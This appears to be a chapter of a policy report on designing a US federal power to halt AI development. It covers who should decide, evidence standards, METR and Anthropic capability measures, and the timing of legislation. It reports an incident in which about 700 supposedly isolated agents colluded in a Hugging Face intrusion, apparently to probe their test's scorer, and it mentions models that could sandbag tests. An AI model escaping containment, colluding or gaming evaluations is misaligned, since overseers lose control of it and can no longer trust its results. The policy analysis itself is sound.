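If the states' main job is to enforce a federal halt order, a federal official or body has to decide when to issue one. That decision-maker could stop a company that poses no danger or let a dangerous one continue, and most ways of preventing one mistake make the other more likely.

### The candidates

A president can act within minutes, see all the classified intelligence and make every department cooperate. Voters also know whom to blame. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that putting several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility." But presidents are the officials most tempted to use an emergency for political ends, as Nixon did with his price freeze and Trump with the border wall. Courts have less to examine, too, when a president signs an order personally.

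A cabinet secretary has expert staff and must give reasons that a court can review. A secretary can also act quickly, as Lutnick's order against Anthropic shows. The usual failure is that the secretary uses emergency powers to pursue the department's other goals, as the Energy Department appears to have done with coal plants.

An independent commission has several members, usually from both parties, who serve long terms and have to debate before they vote. But it can deadlock or lose so many members that it can't act, and a 2026 ruling has removed most of its independence.

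Congress has the strongest claim to speak for the public, and only Congress can authorize a halt that no existing law covers. But its 535 voting members can't study a model's test results quickly. Congress may also follow public opinion, as it did when it kept extending the law that authorized Nixon's price controls.

Federal judges have life tenure, so they don't depend on the President, and they hear both sides. But they can't start a case themselves, and they tend to defer to the government early in an emergency. In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule describe this pattern after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They write that the Supreme Court didn't rule on the President's counterterrorism powers until 2004. The Court ruled against the administration more firmly in 2006 and 2008, but even then it didn't order anyone's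 release.

Requiring several officials to agree, as with the "three keys" for failing financial firms, can make up for the weaknesses of each. But it can also let one reluctant official block a necessary halt, or lead each official to assume that another has checked the evidence.

### How long decisions have taken

The clocks in this table start at different points, so small differences mean little.

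| Decision | Who decided | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding of the 737 MAX, 2019 | Acting FAA Administrator | Hours after the key data arrived; 3 days after the second crash |
| Grounding of the 737-9, 2024 | FAA | 1 day after the door plug came off |
| Takeover of an unwilling financial firm | A federal judge | 24 hours at most, by law |
| Protection of all depositors at two failed banks, 2023 | Two boards and the Treasury secretary | About 2 days |
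| Export order against Anthropic, 2026 | Commerce Secretary | 3 days after the models' release |
| Authorization of military force, 2001 | Congress | 7 days after the attacks |
| COVID-19 public health emergency, 2020 | Health secretary | 11 days after the first confirmed US case |
| Bank rescue law, 2008 | Congress | 13 days after Treasury's draft |
| Patriot Act, expanding surveillance powers, 2001 | Congress | 45 days after the attacks |
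| COVID-19 national emergency, 2020 | President | 53 days after the first confirmed US case |
| End of the CDC's eviction ban, 2021 | Supreme Court | Almost a year after the first ban |
| Ruling on the first Campbell coal order, 2026 | Federal appeals court | Almost 16 months after the order |
| First major ruling on post-2001 detention powers, 2004 | Supreme Court | Almost 3 years after the attacks |

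Having a single decision-maker doesn't guarantee speed. Two boards and a cabinet secretary agreed in two days in 2023, while one President took more than seven weeks in 2020.

Congress can act within a week or two, but in 2001 and 2008 it did so mostly by giving the executive branch money or authority. Courts can issue temporary orders much faster than the final rulings in the table.

### What requiring agreement does

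Suppose three officials are deciding whether to order a halt. Each approves it 90 percent of the time when there is a real emergency and 10 percent of the time when there isn't, and their mistakes are independent.

If all three must agree, the chance of a wrongful halt is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. The chance of a halt in a real emergency is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent, so they would fail to act in more than a quarter of real emergencies.

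If any two of the three are enough, a halt happens when all three approve or when exactly two do, which can happen in three ways. The chance of a wrongful halt is 0.001 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.8 percent. The chance of a rightful one is 0.729 + 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 97.2 percent. This rule is better than a single official on both counts.

The choice between the rules also depends on how common false alarms are. Imagine 1,000 alarms, of which only 10 are real:

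| Rule | Wrongful halts, out of 990 false alarms | Emergencies stopped, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 99 | 9 |
| All three agree | 1 | 7.3 |
| Two of three agree | 28 | 9.7 |

Requiring two of three to agree, instead of all three, would stop about 2.4 more emergencies and cause about 27 more wrongful halts, or about 11 wrongful halts for each extra emergency stopped. That is a good trade if a missed emergency could kill millions of people and a wrongful halt lasts a week, but a much less attractive one if each wrongful halt lasts a year.

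All these figures assume that the officials judge independently, which real officials often don't. If all three follow the same test report, they are no better than one official, with a 10 percent chance of a wrongful halt. If they follow it half the time and otherwise judge independently, unanimity still produces a wrongful halt about 5 percent of the time, roughly fifty times the rate if they were fully independent. The bank regulators agreed quickly in 2023 partly because they were watching the same data, which also made their agreement weaker evidence that they were right.

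Sharing a boss causes a similar problem, because a President who can dismiss all three officials can get three approvals, or three refusals, with one instruction. H.R. 9917 requires the Homeland Security Secretary to consult two other officials. Requiring their consent would add expertise but little independence, because all three serve the President. Congress could add more independence by giving the deciders different sources of information. One could rely on the government's tests, another on outside evaluators, and a judge could also hear from the company.

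### What remains of agency independence

For ninety years, a 1935 Supreme Court decision called *Humphrey's Executor* let Congress protect members of regulatory commissions from dismissal. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed him to fire them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." He didn't accuse them of any of these, but said their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

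On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the President and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them, and that the President must be free to dismiss anyone who exercises such power. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice.

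The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can probably now fire members of dozens of similar agencies at will. The same would almost certainly be true of a new commission that could order companies to stop training AI models.

The Federal Reserve is the main exception. In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage agreements. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), issued the same day as the FTC ruling, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let her stay in office during her lawsuit. The majority held that the law entitled her to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond before any dismissal. It also held that Congress may protect the Fed's governors because the country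 has a long tradition of keeping monetary policy away from politicians. It didn't decide whether the allegations would justify firing her.

Congress should not give the Fed a vote on AI halts, even though its governors are well protected from dismissal. The Fed knows little about AI, and its protection rests on the history of central banking. Jones Day (2026) notes that it is still unclear how much executive power the Fed may exercise while the President can't freely dismiss its governors. Giving the Fed the power to halt AI companies could put that protection at risk.

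Congress can still write voting rules, and the Congressional Research Service suggests minimum attendance and supermajority requirements. On a five-member commission with three members from the President's party, a four-vote requirement would give the other party a veto. But the President could fire the members who disagreed. If the law counted only serving members, as the bank takeover law does for its two-thirds votes, firing opponents would make approval easier. If it counted all five seats, firing them would leave the commission unable to order a halt. Counting all seats protects companies better, but a President who opposed halts could use that rule to disable the commission.

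Congress may have more room to protect the jobs of the people who supply the evidence. The ruling on the FTC left open whether a body that only investigates and informs Congress exercises executive power. Congress might therefore be able to set up an AI testing institute of that kind with a director the President couldn't freely dismiss. The institute could publish its results and send them to the judge reviewing a halt. But a court would be more likely to treat its findings as executive decisions if they legally forced officials to act.

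### The case for one decider and the case for many

Posner and Vermeule argue that legislatures and courts have little choice but to let the executive manage a serious crisis. They borrow from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist of the Weimar period, who thought such institutions "come too late." Few legislators have a strong reason to prepare for a crisis, and once it begins, a large assembly can't keep up with events. The executive therefore acts first, often by stretching an old law, and Congress grants new powers afterward. In 1933, for example, President Franklin Roosevelt regulated banks under a 1917 law on trading with the enemy. The June 2026 export order fits this pattern.

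They don't claim that Congress gives presidents everything they want. They think politics limits presidents more than law does, and that President George W. Bush asserted less power in 2008 than in 2001 because he had lost popularity and credibility. Political limits offer an unpopular AI company little protection, since a popular President might gain support by halting it. Stretching old laws has also become riskier. Menon (2026) points out that Congress wrote many financial emergency powers vaguely so that officials could act quickly, but courts no longer defer to an agency's reading just because a law is ambiguous.

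Bruce Ackerman, another law professor, wanted much more deliberation. After the 2001 attacks, he worried that repeated terrorism would make mass detention without the usual evidence seem normal. In 2004 he proposed letting the executive act alone for a week, or two if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority of legislators could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60 percent of the vote, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent. Opposition legislators would control the oversight committees and see all the documents.

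The rising threshold is meant to make officials act moderately from the start, because they know they will soon need their opponents' votes. It also lets legislators support the first response without committing to a permanent one. The New York Review of Books objected that Ackerman's plan substituted legislative votes for the prompt court review that detainees normally get. In *Self-Defeating Proposals*, Vermeule (2006) argued that Ackerman's diagnosis of the problem ruled out his solution.

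The 80 percent rule fits AI badly. After a terrorist attack, public fear usually fades and the immediate danger may too, but a dangerous model can stay dangerous indefinitely. Twenty-one senators could end the halt even if the evidence against the model had grown stronger. If Congress wrote the escalating thresholds into an ordinary statute, a later Congress could also repeal them by the normal process. Requiring a simple majority for each extension of an industry-wide halt is a better use of Ackerman's idea.

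### A brief stop, then more consent

The best compromise is a law with two stages. One official could order a company to pause a training run or the internal use of a model for up to 15 days, the limit in the grid law. The company would have to preserve the weights and would keep possession of them. The order would then lapse unless it was extended. Extending it for a single model would require approval from a second official and a judge, and an industry-wide halt would require a vote of Congress.

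The law should name the official responsible for the first decision, because giving many people the power to act doesn't ensure that any of them will. Perez describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a transit station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026 and died ten days later. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use.

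The earlier arithmetic shows why staging helps. Suppose one official can order a brief stop, and continuing it requires two votes from three new reviewers with the same error rates. The chance that a false alarm leads to a long halt is 10 percent of 2.8 percent, or 0.28 percent. The chance that a real emergency does is 90 percent of 97.2 percent, or about 87.5 percent. Compared with requiring three officials to agree at the start, this stops many more emergencies and allows only slightly more wrongful long halts. The drawback is that 10 percent of false alarms cause a brief stop.

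Halting a training run does fairly little harm, because the run can usually resume from a saved copy. Withdrawing a public model that hospitals use does much more harm. An order to withdraw a public model should therefore need a second approval before it takes effect, unless an attack is already under way.

The reviewers also need new evidence within the 15 days, which may be too little time. In January 2024 the FAA took 18 days to approve an inspection method for a fault that mechanics could see. Unless evaluators outside the ordering agency started testing the model on the first day, the reviewers would have the same evidence as the first official, and their approval would add little. They might also approve almost any halt, because nobody wants to be responsible for restarting a model that later causes a disaster.

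Posner and Vermeule would probably expect Congress to approve most of what the executive asked for in the second stage. That is a real risk, but Congress doesn't always give in. The House voted down the first bank rescue bill, and both chambers voted to end the border wall emergency.

Staging offers much less protection against a President who refuses to halt a dangerous company. The President could dismiss the official before the first order, or appoint a successor who would lift it. Congress could require written reasons within a day from anyone who dismissed the official or cancelled an order early, and could require the testing institute to send its results directly to members of Congress. These measures would expose a bad decision quickly, but Congress would still have to override the President's veto to impose a halt by law.

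## What evidence should justify a halt

Under a two-stage law, the official who orders the first 15-day halt must have evidence to justify it, and reviewers should need stronger evidence to extend it. Congress would have to specify what kind of event justifies a halt and how sure officials must be that it has happened.

### Harm, behavior and speed

A trigger for a halt can depend on harm an AI system has already caused, on observed behavior such as resisting shutdown, or on a measurement of how capable a system is or how fast AI research is moving.

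Harm is the easiest evidence to prove, but in an intelligence explosion it may come too late for a halt to work. The main reason, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), is that training a model is easier to prevent than using it afterward. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 processors, so a government can prevent it by watching a small number of large data centers. Running the finished model takes only a few processors, and its weights are easy to copy, so nobody could be confident that every copy had been deleted. If the model can do AI research, people could use it to make rapid progress without another large training run. Barnett adds that officials may not recognize the point of no return when they reach it.

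Like Scher, Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so he has a stake in the answer. His argument is strongest for a model that could cause a catastrophe or help build another model that could. For smaller dangers, such as an agent that breaks into one company's computers, waiting for the first incident is much more reasonable.

Behavior can give an earlier warning, and several of the covered incidents in H.R. 9917 are behaviors. But behavior can be hard to interpret. The first public account of the Hugging Face intrusion described a single system that strayed while pursuing its goal in a test. Perez recounts that investigations replaced that account in late August, five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. They found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them had joined the attack, apparently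 to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. An official deciding in the first week would have misunderstood what the agents were doing but would have known that they had escaped. A behavior trigger should therefore name acts that investigators can confirm, such as escaping a test environment, and should not depend on the system's goals.

A measurement of capability or speed could justify a halt before anything goes wrong. Only this kind of trigger would cover the well-behaved internal research project that H.R. 9917 misses. It is also the hardest to justify using, because officials must show both that the measurement reflects what the system can do and that this ability makes a disaster likely enough to stop the work.

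### How sure officials must be

American law already has several standards that Congress could borrow.

| Standard | What it requires | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Mere suspicion | A hunch or an unsupported allegation | Not enough for an immediate NRC order |
| Adequate evidence | Trustworthy facts that would lead a cautious person to believe the charge | An immediate NRC order |
| Imminent hazard | Likely serious harm during the time a normal proceeding would take | Suspending a pesticide |
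| Substantial evidence | Enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion | A court's check on many agency findings |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Proof that a fact is highly probable | Committing someone to a psychiatric hospital |

The table lists the standards roughly from weak to strong, but they don't all measure the same thing. "Adequate evidence" resembles the probable cause that police need to arrest someone. "Imminent hazard" describes the danger more than the proof, and it is easier to meet than it sounds. In a 1972 pesticide case, a federal appeals court held that serious harm need only be substantially likely within the year or two that the ordinary process would take. "Substantial evidence" is mainly a test for judges, who may have to uphold a finding they would not have made themselves.

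Clear and convincing evidence of a catastrophe would be almost impossible to get in advance. Suspicion alone is too weak a standard, because a rival could trigger a halt by spreading a rumor. It seems right to require adequate evidence for the first halt and stronger evidence to extend it.

What officials must prove matters even more than the standard of proof. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld limits on lead in gasoline, reasoning that "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can endanger the public. An AI law could likewise require strong evidence of a fact, such as a model having copied its own weights to an outside server, but only a modest probability that disaster would follow.

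### When a halt is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows how low the probability of danger could be and still justify a halt. Suppose the danger is real with probability p and, if real, would cause a loss L. A halt would prevent a fraction e of that loss, and would cost C whether or not the danger is real.

Without a halt, the expected loss is pL. With one, the expected loss is C + p(1 − e)L, because the halt has a cost and may not fully work. Halting is better when

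C + p(1 − e)L < pL

Officials should halt development when p, the probability of a catastrophic loss without a halt, is greater than C/(eL), where C is the cost of a halt, L is the size of the loss, and e is the fraction of that loss a halt would prevent. If a halt costs 1 unit, the loss would be 100 units, and a halt would prevent half of it, the threshold is 1/(0.5 × 100), or 2 percent.

People disagree about all of these inputs, and the threshold moves a long way when they change:

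| Assumption | Halt when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| C = 1, L = 100, e = 0.5 | 2% |
| The halt costs ten times as much (C = 10) | 20% |
| The loss is ten times as large (L = 1,000) | 0.2% |
| The halt prevents only a tenth of the loss (e = 0.1) | 10% |
| The halt costs ten times as much and prevents only a tenth of the loss | 100%, so never |

Most arguments about halting AI are about how much harm a catastrophe would do, but how much a halt would reduce the risk deserves as much attention. Stopping one company achieves little if a rival is a month behind. If the rival is less careful, the halt could even increase the danger, and then it would not be justified however likely a catastrophe was.

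Someone who fears human extinction might also set L so high that a one-in-a-million chance would be enough to justify a halt. The rule would then no longer be useful, because nobody can tell a one-in-a-million danger from a one-in-a-billion one, and officials could justify halting almost any company at any time. This is a good reason to keep requiring adequate evidence separately.

The rule also compares halting now only with never halting, so it leaves out the option of waiting to decide. Waiting is better if a decisive test will be ready next week and the danger is very unlikely to arrive before then.

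### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones, and that 1 percent of models are dangerous. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, about 15 percent, are dangerous.

About 85 percent of this test's alarms are false, and a company's lawyers could truthfully tell a judge so. But an alarm still has about a 15 percent chance of being correct, which is far above the 2 percent threshold for a brief, inexpensive stop. A single alarm would therefore justify that stop, but not a long halt that costs ten times as much, for which the threshold is 20 percent.

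A second test of the flagged models could reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first test and its errors were independent, it would flag 81 of the 90 dangerous models and about 25 of the 495 safe ones. About 77 percent of the models that failed both tests would be dangerous.

These results depend heavily on how rare dangerous models are. If only one in 1,000 were dangerous, a single alarm would be right less than 2 percent of the time, too rarely to justify even the brief stop. The error rates are also guesses, because nobody has a collection of catastrophically dangerous models on which to calibrate a test. If a model can recognize a test and deliberately do badly, the true detection rate could be far below 90 percent.

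### Time horizons as a trigger

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure of AI progress. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the length of task that a model fails half the time. That length, measured in human working time, is the model's 50 percent time horizon.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

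A law could let officials act once a model reaches a set time horizon, but they would often be unable to tell whether it had. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If the legal limit had been 40 hours, both sides could have cited that result in court. METR's Ajeya Cotra explained the problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The tests had few very long tasks, METR often had to guess how long people would need for them, and the best models were close to solving the whole set. METR added much longer tasks in November, which should help until models can solve those too.

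The tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score all of them, that none involves working with other agents, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR has tried to address the first problem by adding tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

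OpenAI's internal figures support the critics. The company estimated in *Research acceleration* that its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of a few hours on OpenAI's real research, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between real-world data and the forecasts is growing. His critique uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has released less detail. Even so, a law that relied on METR's horizon could trigger a halt long before AI systems could run a research program.

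METR has proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon, which is closer to what a halt law needs. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a person produce the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is cheaper. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, and estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300. Human effort cost about $2,500 for each one percent of improvement, but METR based that figure on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. These results come from a single task, which is too little evidence for a legal trigger.

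### Anthropic's measures of its own research

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research its Claude models lead under human supervision. Anthropic put the share at under 1 percent in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. The company notes that it used its own models to make these ratings. Benjamin Todd, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated Anthropic's data and expected Claude to lead the company's internal research by mid-2027.

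The index is easy to understand but does not measure the speed of research. If Claude led 90 percent of the work and people still had to do the slowest 10 percent, research might not go much faster. A company could also raise or lower its score by changing what counts as leading the work.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a speed threshold, which the company would reach when AI accelerated research enough to produce two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to make its AI harder to steal and start monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development before then.

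METR examined Anthropic's pace from August 12 to October 29. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed about 80 percent of the current speedup to AI.

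Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and the pace before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also gave very little weight to informal polls in which staff put their own speedup at up to 12 times, because one person's faster work doesn't accelerate a whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had similarly found that an earlier staff survey offered little evidence about Anthropic's overall risk.

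Experts and Anthropic's own documents have given different answers about whether the company has crossed this line. In August Anthropic said it had not. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed their early-warning threshold. In early November the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors in a securities filing the next day that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models."

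Zinner observes that both documents can be correct because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction. A law that used "a sustained doubling" as its trigger would have to specify which of these it measures. It would also have to fix a baseline period, define how many months count as sustained, and include unreleased models. Including unreleased models matters because an estimate in the system card for Haiku 5.5, a released model, was 1.7 times, and METR reached its higher figure by adding newer internal models.

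A proven doubling would be better evidence that officials should start inspecting the company than that a halt was necessary. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. The law could then allow a halt if the company reached the threshold without the promised security and monitoring. An inspector could check for those safeguards much more easily than they could check a forecast of disaster. This approach would fail if the safeguards were too weak, so officials would still need the power to act on other evidence of danger.

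### Who holds the evidence

The companies hold almost all the evidence about internal research. Under the California and New York reporting laws, officials learn about critical incidents, but a company whose research is going unusually well has no incident to report. OpenAI has proposed that labs be required to track and publish signs that AI is accelerating its own development. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI also published data on how well its models predict text after their first stage of training, and suggested using this as a measure of pace. That measure would capture little of the skills that models acquire in later training.

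METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much an outside evaluator can learn with a company's help. Anthropic provided scores for unreleased models, computing data and about 15 staff interviews, though it withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR then submitted a report of around 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them, but readers have to trust its judgment on much of the rest.

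Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason not to publish them, but a poor one for withholding them from a judge or a few officials who could protect them. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the company. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence that a stop must be based on. Embedded evaluators would also need that right, so that a company could not decide what they saw.

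The government may also have secret evidence, such as intelligence that a foreign service has stolen a model's weights. A judge could read it under seal, and the company's lawyers could see it if they had security clearances. The company should at least get a summary of what it needs to fix. The basis of the June 2026 directive was undisclosed, which made it harder for Anthropic to know what to fix.

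### The incentive not to measure

If a high score can stop a company's research, the company has a reason not to run the test. It could also withhold its strongest model from evaluators or choose tests that make the model look weak. Anthropic invited METR in when no law penalized a company for what evaluators found, and it might be less open under a law that did.

Companies can also have an incentive to overstate their progress. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR did its work, and investors like fast progress. Officials should therefore not assume that a company's own figures are too low.

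Congress could reduce the first problem by requiring developers to test every large internal model, with an outside body choosing the tests and changing them often. Refusing the tests could itself justify a halt, as missing safety data can in a drug trial. If every worrying result led straight to a halt, the developers who looked hardest for danger would be the first to have their training runs halted. Officials could therefore give companies that promptly reported such a result a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent.

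## Passing the law before a crisis or during one

Congress could write these rules now, using the evidence available, or wait until an emergency shows what they need to cover. In practice it was waiting as of early December 2026, when neither chamber had passed a bill that would let officials halt an AI system.

### The case for acting early

Legislators who write a halt law before anyone needs it have more time to debate how it could be abused. They may also bargain more fairly if they don't know which party will hold the power or which company will face the first order. Legislators who imagine a president from the other party using the law have a reason to want judges and time limits. At the moment, though, they can guess who would be involved, because President Trump's term runs until January 2029 and there are only a few leading AI companies. Congress could delay the law's start until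 after the next presidential election, but then nobody could use it for two years.

Agencies also need time to prepare. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that if AI becomes a serious national security problem, the federal government will have to do most of the regulating, and that it can't build the necessary expertise in days or even months. He thinks a federal framework could be worth enacting even if the Commerce Department ran it badly at first, because the legal authority would already exist when officials became willing to use it.

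An agency can also rehearse a power it already has. The electricity industry's GridEx exercises, held every two years, have let companies and officials practice for grid emergency orders. Rehearsing is useful only if someone acts on the results. In 2019 the federal health department simulated a flu pandemic that began in China. The exercise exposed supply shortages and confusion over who was in charge, and both problems recurred with COVID-19 a few months later.

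Barnett adds that governments may entirely lose the ability to stop AI. He lists fifteen developments that could cause this. He rates four as reversible, including the political influence of AI companies, and six as difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and society's dependence on AI. He rates the other five as almost impossible to reverse, including improvements in training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

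Barnett cites estimates that better training methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years (10^26 ÷ 3^3). A developer could then train it in a much smaller data center, which inspectors would be less likely to notice.

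This is a better argument for early monitoring than for an early halt power. Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and making companies report what their models can do, and he notes that none of this amounts to a halt. A halt statute would not keep chips from spreading, but it would need to exist before someone trained a model that could automate AI research, because copies of the model would be so hard to delete. The same arithmetic also means that any computing threshold legislators write into an early law will soon be out of date.

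### The case for waiting

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wants Congress to act but concedes that good policy was hard to design while nobody knew what form AI's effects would take. That difficulty is the best reason to wait. The testing exclusion in H.R. 9917 illustrates it, since the exclusion probably rules out the Hugging Face incident.

Waiting also means that no official has a standby power to abuse in the meantime. A real emergency might give Congress both the votes to pass a law and the facts to write a good one.

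The events of 2026 don't support that hope very well. More than four months after the Hugging Face break-in came to light, H.R. 9917 was still in committee. In November, outages disrupted email, air travel and banking. Sanders cited them when he called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech on December 2, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. But Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, had already announced that an investigation found no cyberattack, as Giella reported. The public may demand action long before anyone agrees on what happened, and Congress would have to vote in the meantime.

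### What happened after September 11

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 is the best-known American law passed in a crisis. It expanded the government's search and surveillance powers, and many of the new powers came from proposals that Congress had previously declined to pass. Attorney General John Ashcroft wanted the law within a week. The House Judiciary Committee negotiated a compromise with more safeguards and approved it 36–0. On the day of the House vote, House leaders replaced the compromise with a bill closer to the Senate's, which few members had time to read. The Senate passed the final version 98–1, and President Bush signed it on October 26, 45 days after the September 11 attacks.

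So the crisis produced enough votes to pass the law, but it also let the leadership discard the most careful draft. The same could easily happen to an AI bill, and anyone with a draft ready would have a great advantage, whether they wanted strong safeguards or none.

Congress set sixteen of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent and extended the other two, including section 215, which let investigators demand business records. The National Security Agency secretly relied on section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, which the public learned only from leaked documents in 2013. Two years later a federal appeals court held that section 215 had never authorized this. Congress then banned the bulk collection but renewed the section, which lapsed in March 2020, more than fourteen years after its original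 expiry date.

Another provision let police search a home and notify the owner later. It had no expiry date, and in 2013 less than 1% of requests for such warrants concerned terrorism.

The expiry dates did some good because they made Congress review the law, and the 2006 renewal added some protections. But most legislators voted on renewal without understanding how the government was using section 215. An AI halt law should therefore require that, before any vote to extend it, officials disclose how they have used it.

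Laws drafted calmly seem to have better rules, but a president can still ignore them. Congress wrote the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 over several years, after Senate investigators exposed spying on Americans. The act required a special court's approval for most spying on people inside the country, which was a much stronger safeguard than the PATRIOT Act's drafters wanted. In the weeks after September 11, President Bush secretly authorized surveillance without the court's approval.

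Scholars disagree about whether crisis laws usually outlive their crises. Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows in each emergency and never fully shrinks back. Posner and Vermeule doubt that this is a general pattern. The 2001 authorization of military force is still in effect after 25 years, while the Treasury's power to buy assets under the 2008 rescue ended on schedule in 2010. The reason may be that spending programs end when the money runs out, while agencies come to depend on powers they use every day. But these are only a few famous cases, and laws passed in calm times also last, since a statute is permanent unless Congress limits it. The evidence supports writing an expiry date into any halt law, whether Congress passes it before a crisis or during one.

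### A bill kept ready

As a middle course, Congress could debate and draft a halt bill now, leave it unenacted, and adopt rules guaranteeing a quick vote on it in an emergency. The rules could give committees two days to act, limit debate and forbid amendments. Congress has used similar procedures for trade agreements since the 1970s. No official would hold the power until the bill became law, and legislators would vote knowing what had gone wrong.

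Either chamber can set this guarantee aside, because the Constitution lets each chamber change its own rules. In April 2008 President Bush sent Congress a trade agreement with Colombia, which set a deadline for a vote. The House voted 224–195 to remove the deadline, and Congress didn't approve the agreement until 2011. In March 2025 House leaders wanted to avoid a forced vote on an emergency that President Trump had used to justify some of his tariffs, so the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session wouldn't count toward the deadline for that vote.

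A draft that only the executive branch has seen is not much use either. Treasury officials outlined a bank rescue in an April 2008 memo called "Break the Glass," but in the three-page proposal they sent Congress that September, they still asked for power no court could review. Since the Eisenhower administration, officials have kept classified drafts of emergency orders and messages to Congress ready for a president to use. Congress would have to write its AI bill in public to get the benefit of early bargaining.

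A bill drafted in advance but held until a crisis would still need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Agencies could not hire inspectors or rehearse orders under it until it became law. Passing it would take legislators at least several days, which might be too long to stop a training run or an attack. A prepared bill is therefore a poor substitute for existing authority to order a short first halt, but it would suit the later vote on whether to extend an industry-wide halt. Congress could write the extension resolution now and leave only the dates and evidence to fill in.

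### The White House and the veto

On September 16, 2026, Kennedy tried to pass his bill for a company-held switch by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. Senator Paul objected and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay, according to Anews. Because one senator could stop the bill, its failure is little evidence of how many would have voted for it. Kennedy was pessimistic about broader legislation. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports him saying that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections, and probably also during the lame duck session between the election and the new Congress in January.

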